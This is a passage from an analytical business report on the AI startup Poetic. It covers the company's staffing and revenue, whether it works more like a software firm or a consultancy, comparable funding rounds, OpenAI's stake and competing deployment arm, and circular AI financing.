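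The company has since grown well beyond four people. In a ZipRecruiter ad for someone to run recruiting, Poetic refers to "40+ hires" and says many will be forward-deployed. Forty people at the advertised $150,000 to $225,000 would add $6 million to $9 million a year in salaries. That could use up most of a $10 million run rate, though the new $50 million would cover it for more than five years. The 2025 profit is therefore weak evidence that Poetic is profitable now.

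The job board Hotfix currently lists Poetic at 1 to 50 employees, while another, Simplify, lists 51 to 200. The lower range seems safer because Simplify also puts the headquarters in Manhattan Beach, whereas Poetic's own advertisements list San Francisco and New York as the only work locations.

Poetic doesn't publish its prices. The best available indication is an advertisement on Hotfix for its first head of sales, whose job includes closing deals worth at least $1 million a year each. Ten such contracts would produce a $10 million run rate, but four employees could hardly have served ten large companies. A few customers probably paid several million dollars each, so losing one would have significantly reduced revenue.

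The recruiting advertisement also suggests dependence on a few customers. It mentions "over half a million production runs" in total, at "98%+ quality" (a point lower than in the press release). Chime alone accounts for 500,000 disputes, so it may be the source of most runs. Revenue could be spread differently, since a run that replaces hours of work at AIG is presumably worth far more than a card dispute.

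### Software or a service

Investors pay high multiples of revenue for software companies because they can write a product once and sell it many times. A consultancy has to do the work again for each client, so its costs grow with its sales. Poetic resembles both. Its programming language, editor and compiler are the same for every client, but SoFi's unwritten rules are of little use to Chime, and SoFi is unlikely to want Poetic to share them.

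Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year and an engineer costs $250,000, including benefits and travel. If two engineers spend six months building the program and then leave, they cost $250,000 in the first year. If the program afterwards takes up a tenth of one engineer's time, that falls to $25,000 a year, and ten established customers need one engineer between them. But if both engineers have to stay, they cost $500,000 every year, and ten customers need twenty engineers. (All these figures are invented.)

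The best evidence that Poetic is closer to a software company than a consultancy is its tiny staff in 2025. With four employees, its $10 million run rate came to $2.5 million each, while large consultancies usually take in less than half a million per employee. Four people couldn't have produced that much by consulting alone unless they charged extraordinary fees. The SoFi project is also evidence, if its five weeks included most of the engineers' work.

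Poetic's plan to spend the new money on a larger forward-deployed team suggests the opposite. When the company was called Forge, it advertised the job as taking charge of the largest customers and of each deployment from start to finish. Wagner told theCUBE that the work is "quite hands-on" and that even a perfect product needs people to get the customer's staff to use it. She also said that experts' feedback continues indefinitely after launch. The customer employs those experts, so Poetic doesn't pay for that part of the continuing work.

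Palantir, where some of Poetic's leaders used to work, shows that a company can start with this much manual work and still end up with the finances of a software company. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, rose from about 67% in 2019 to about 80% in 2024. But Palantir, founded in 2003, didn't make a full-year profit until 2023.

To judge whether Poetic is closer to a software company or a consultancy, an investor would want to know how many weeks of engineers' time the tenth fraud program took compared with the first. Some of that work, such as the card networks' deadlines and the chargeback types, should carry over between banks. The investor would also want to know whether a customer can add a second procedure without calling Poetic's engineers back, and how much of the revenue recurs each year. Gross margin would be useful only if it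 counts the on-site engineers as a cost of serving customers, because a company doing consulting work can report a software-like margin by booking them under sales or research.

### Two other rounds of 2026

Poetic's valuation wasn't unusual for the time. John Furrier, interviewing Wagner the day after the announcement, called $50 million "kind of a small series A" compared with the biggest ones.

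Two weeks later Kleiner Perkins announced another investment in cheaper AI, this time in Sail Research. The company raised $80 million across its seed round and Series A at a $450 million valuation, according to Lazarus (2026), in *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*. Sail runs language models for agents that work for hours at a time. It gives up quick responses to get more work out of each chip, and its co-founder Neil Movva claims that customers often pay three to ten times less than for comparable services.

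Sail's founders had reunited in late 2025 to build its service, which opened only in March. Poetic had been operating since 2023, had large customers and, according to its investor, was profitable, yet its valuation was only about a tenth higher than Sail's. This suggests either that Poetic was fairly cheap or that investors were paying a lot for anything that might cut AI bills. It is hard to tell which without knowing Sail's revenue.

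Poetic and Sail also weaken each other's case a little. Poetic saves money by using fewer tokens and Sail by making each token cheaper, so if Sail succeeds, a bank has less to gain from replacing its agents with Poetic's software. Kleiner Perkins also owns part of Together AI, an established company that hosts models and could compete with Sail. A venture firm can back rival approaches and do very well if only one works, so OpenAI's investment in Poetic doesn't necessarily mean it expects Poetic's approach to win.

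Greenboard's software is closer to Poetic's field. It sells compliance software in which AI does the routine tasks and human experts oversee it, and it raised a $15.5 million Series A in May, according to Fortune (2026). Poetic's round was more than three times as large, but the two products aren't close substitutes, since Greenboard replaces a customer's older compliance software and Poetic mainly replaces manual work.

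### Why OpenAI might want a stake

OpenAI has invested in Poetic, which promises to use fewer of the tokens OpenAI sells. Neither company has explained the investment or disclosed the size of OpenAI's stake. Poetic's press release and recruiting advertisement list OpenAI as an investor, but Wagner left it out of her launch post, which named four other investors, and out of her interviews that week. Poetic may prefer not to advertise an AI lab as an owner because it tells customers they overpay such labs.

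OpenAI may also have invested earlier than the headlines suggest. Renata's *Forward Deployed Engineer at Forge*, an undated advertisement from before the company changed its name, describes it as "Backed by Founders Fund and OpenAI" and doesn't mention Kleiner Perkins. It could date from the seed stage, or from the weeks when the new round was agreed but not yet public.

The simplest motive is a financial return, but even a very good one would hardly show in OpenAI's accounts. If it paid $5 million for 1% of Poetic, and Poetic grew to be worth $10 billion without issuing more shares, the stake would be worth $100 million. OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly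 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), 2,500 times Poetic's valuation.

Access to large companies is a more interesting possible motive. AIG is building its agents with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so a stake in Poetic, which also supplies AIG, might help OpenAI learn what such customers want. The stake wouldn't give OpenAI much more than that, because a small shareholder normally receives financial reports but has no claim on customers' data, which Poetic says it doesn't keep.

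OpenAI could also earn a little from Poetic's own use of models to write and repair the programs. In the worked month, building the program took 500 million tokens, which would cost $500 at the price assumed there. But Poetic hasn't said that it uses OpenAI's models. Wagner told theCUBE that the company has "deep partnerships with a lot of the labs", which suggests that it doesn't depend on one.

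Poetic's effect on OpenAI's sales depends on what Poetic's customers would have done otherwise. In a later month of the same example, the program used 6% as many tokens as the agent. Those tokens are new business for the model's supplier if a bank would otherwise have kept using staff, but the supplier loses 94% of the sale if the bank would have used an agent. At equal prices, OpenAI would therefore lose revenue overall if more than about one in seventeen of Poetic's customers would otherwise have run agents on its models. Wagner argues that companies can't trust agents with this work, which implies that few would have, but that becomes less true as agents improve.

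OpenAI couldn't have protected those sales by staying out, because Poetic already had customers, and Kleiner Perkins and Founders Fund were ready to fund the company. Since Poetic would exist either way, OpenAI was better off owning some of it. A stake this small would replace almost none of the revenue OpenAI would lose if fixed programs displaced agents across the economy, so it is a weak hedge, though people sometimes call it one. OpenAI would benefit mostly by learning early whether that displacement is happening.

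The tension may grow, because a supplier under pressure to raise short-term revenue has less reason to help customers use fewer tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on that instead of adding users. This came six months after the Poetic round and can't explain it.

The Next Web has a broader theory that OpenAI is funding a network of start-ups that extend its technology and depend on it. Its other example is Isara, which builds swarms of agents. The theory fits a company that needs a lot of computing from OpenAI better than it fits Poetic, whose programs are designed to need very little.

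### OpenAI's own engineers on site

OpenAI was already moving into Poetic's kind of work. In December 2025 it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds businesses that could benefit from new technology. OpenAI (2025) said the partnership would start with accounting and IT services because they run "high-volume, rules-driven, workflow-heavy processes", a description that would also fit card disputes. In exchange for the stake, OpenAI provided staff time and other resources instead of cash, according to *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025).

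OpenAI took a much larger step on 11 May 2026, a month before Poetic's announcement, when it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI controls and mostly owns the company, and the investment firm TPG leads the 19 outside partners. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 forward-deployed engineers and other deployment specialists. In July the new company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Northslope's founders came from Palantir.

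A typical OpenAI project starts with a search for the work where AI could help most. OpenAI's engineers and the customer's managers choose a few procedures, and the engineers then work inside the customer's company to build, test and launch systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and tools. Poetic's projects begin in almost the same way, but its engineers try to leave behind code that seldom calls a model.

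*全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, gives some idea of what this takes. OpenAI places one to five engineers with a customer for months to years. At the Spanish bank BBVA, one of them helped rebuild a tool for analysing credit risk, partly by adding agents that check the work of other agents. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Poetic claims 99% on other tasks, so the two results aren't comparable, but the BBVA result shows that an agent system can be far from deciding cases alone even with help from the model's supplier. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company and has an interest in its success.

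OpenAI is therefore both an owner of Poetic and a likely competitor for the same contracts. The Deployment Company has 80 times as much money as Poetic raised, and it can tell customers that it knows which models are coming next. Poetic might reasonably be careful about what it shows OpenAI. The Deployment Company also plans to buy other firms, so Poetic could become a target. A small stake would give OpenAI some familiarity with Poetic before making an offer, but no right to buy it unless the investors agreed to such a right.

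### Circular financing

In a circular deal, money goes from a supplier to a customer and back. A chip maker might invest $1 billion in an AI lab, which then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion in sales and owns part of the lab, but no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal can still make sense if the lab uses the chips to build something people want. If the lab fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

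Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) counted the Thrive stake among OpenAI's circular deals. Thrive Capital, which set up Thrive Holdings, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI in turn owns part of Thrive Holdings, whose businesses are to use OpenAI's technology.

The Bank of England has since raised the same concern. Its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank expected the large technology companies that run data centres to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments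 at over $4 trillion. Much of the financing is opaque because separate legal entities borrow the money, backed by leases and guarantees from the technology companies.

Very little of this applies to Poetic. Investors bought shares with the $50 million, so there is no loan to default on, and they can lose only what they put in. Poetic plans to spend most of the money on staff. Even if OpenAI had provided all of it and Poetic had spent every dollar on OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have received only as much as it earns in about 11 hours. Founders Fund has invested in both companies, which makes the ownership loosely circular, but the sums are far too small to make either company look healthier than it is.

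A fall in AI share prices could still hurt Poetic by making its next funding round harder to raise. That would matter more once it has hired dozens of engineers than it would have in 2025, when four people could live on what customers paid.

The Bank also warns in its report that AI is tying financial firms together through common technologies and providers, so one failure can disrupt many of them. This warning fits Poetic better, although the company has only three named customers and is far too small to cause such disruption now. If ten large banks used its software to handle disputes, a faulty update to the shared compiler could delay refunds at all ten.
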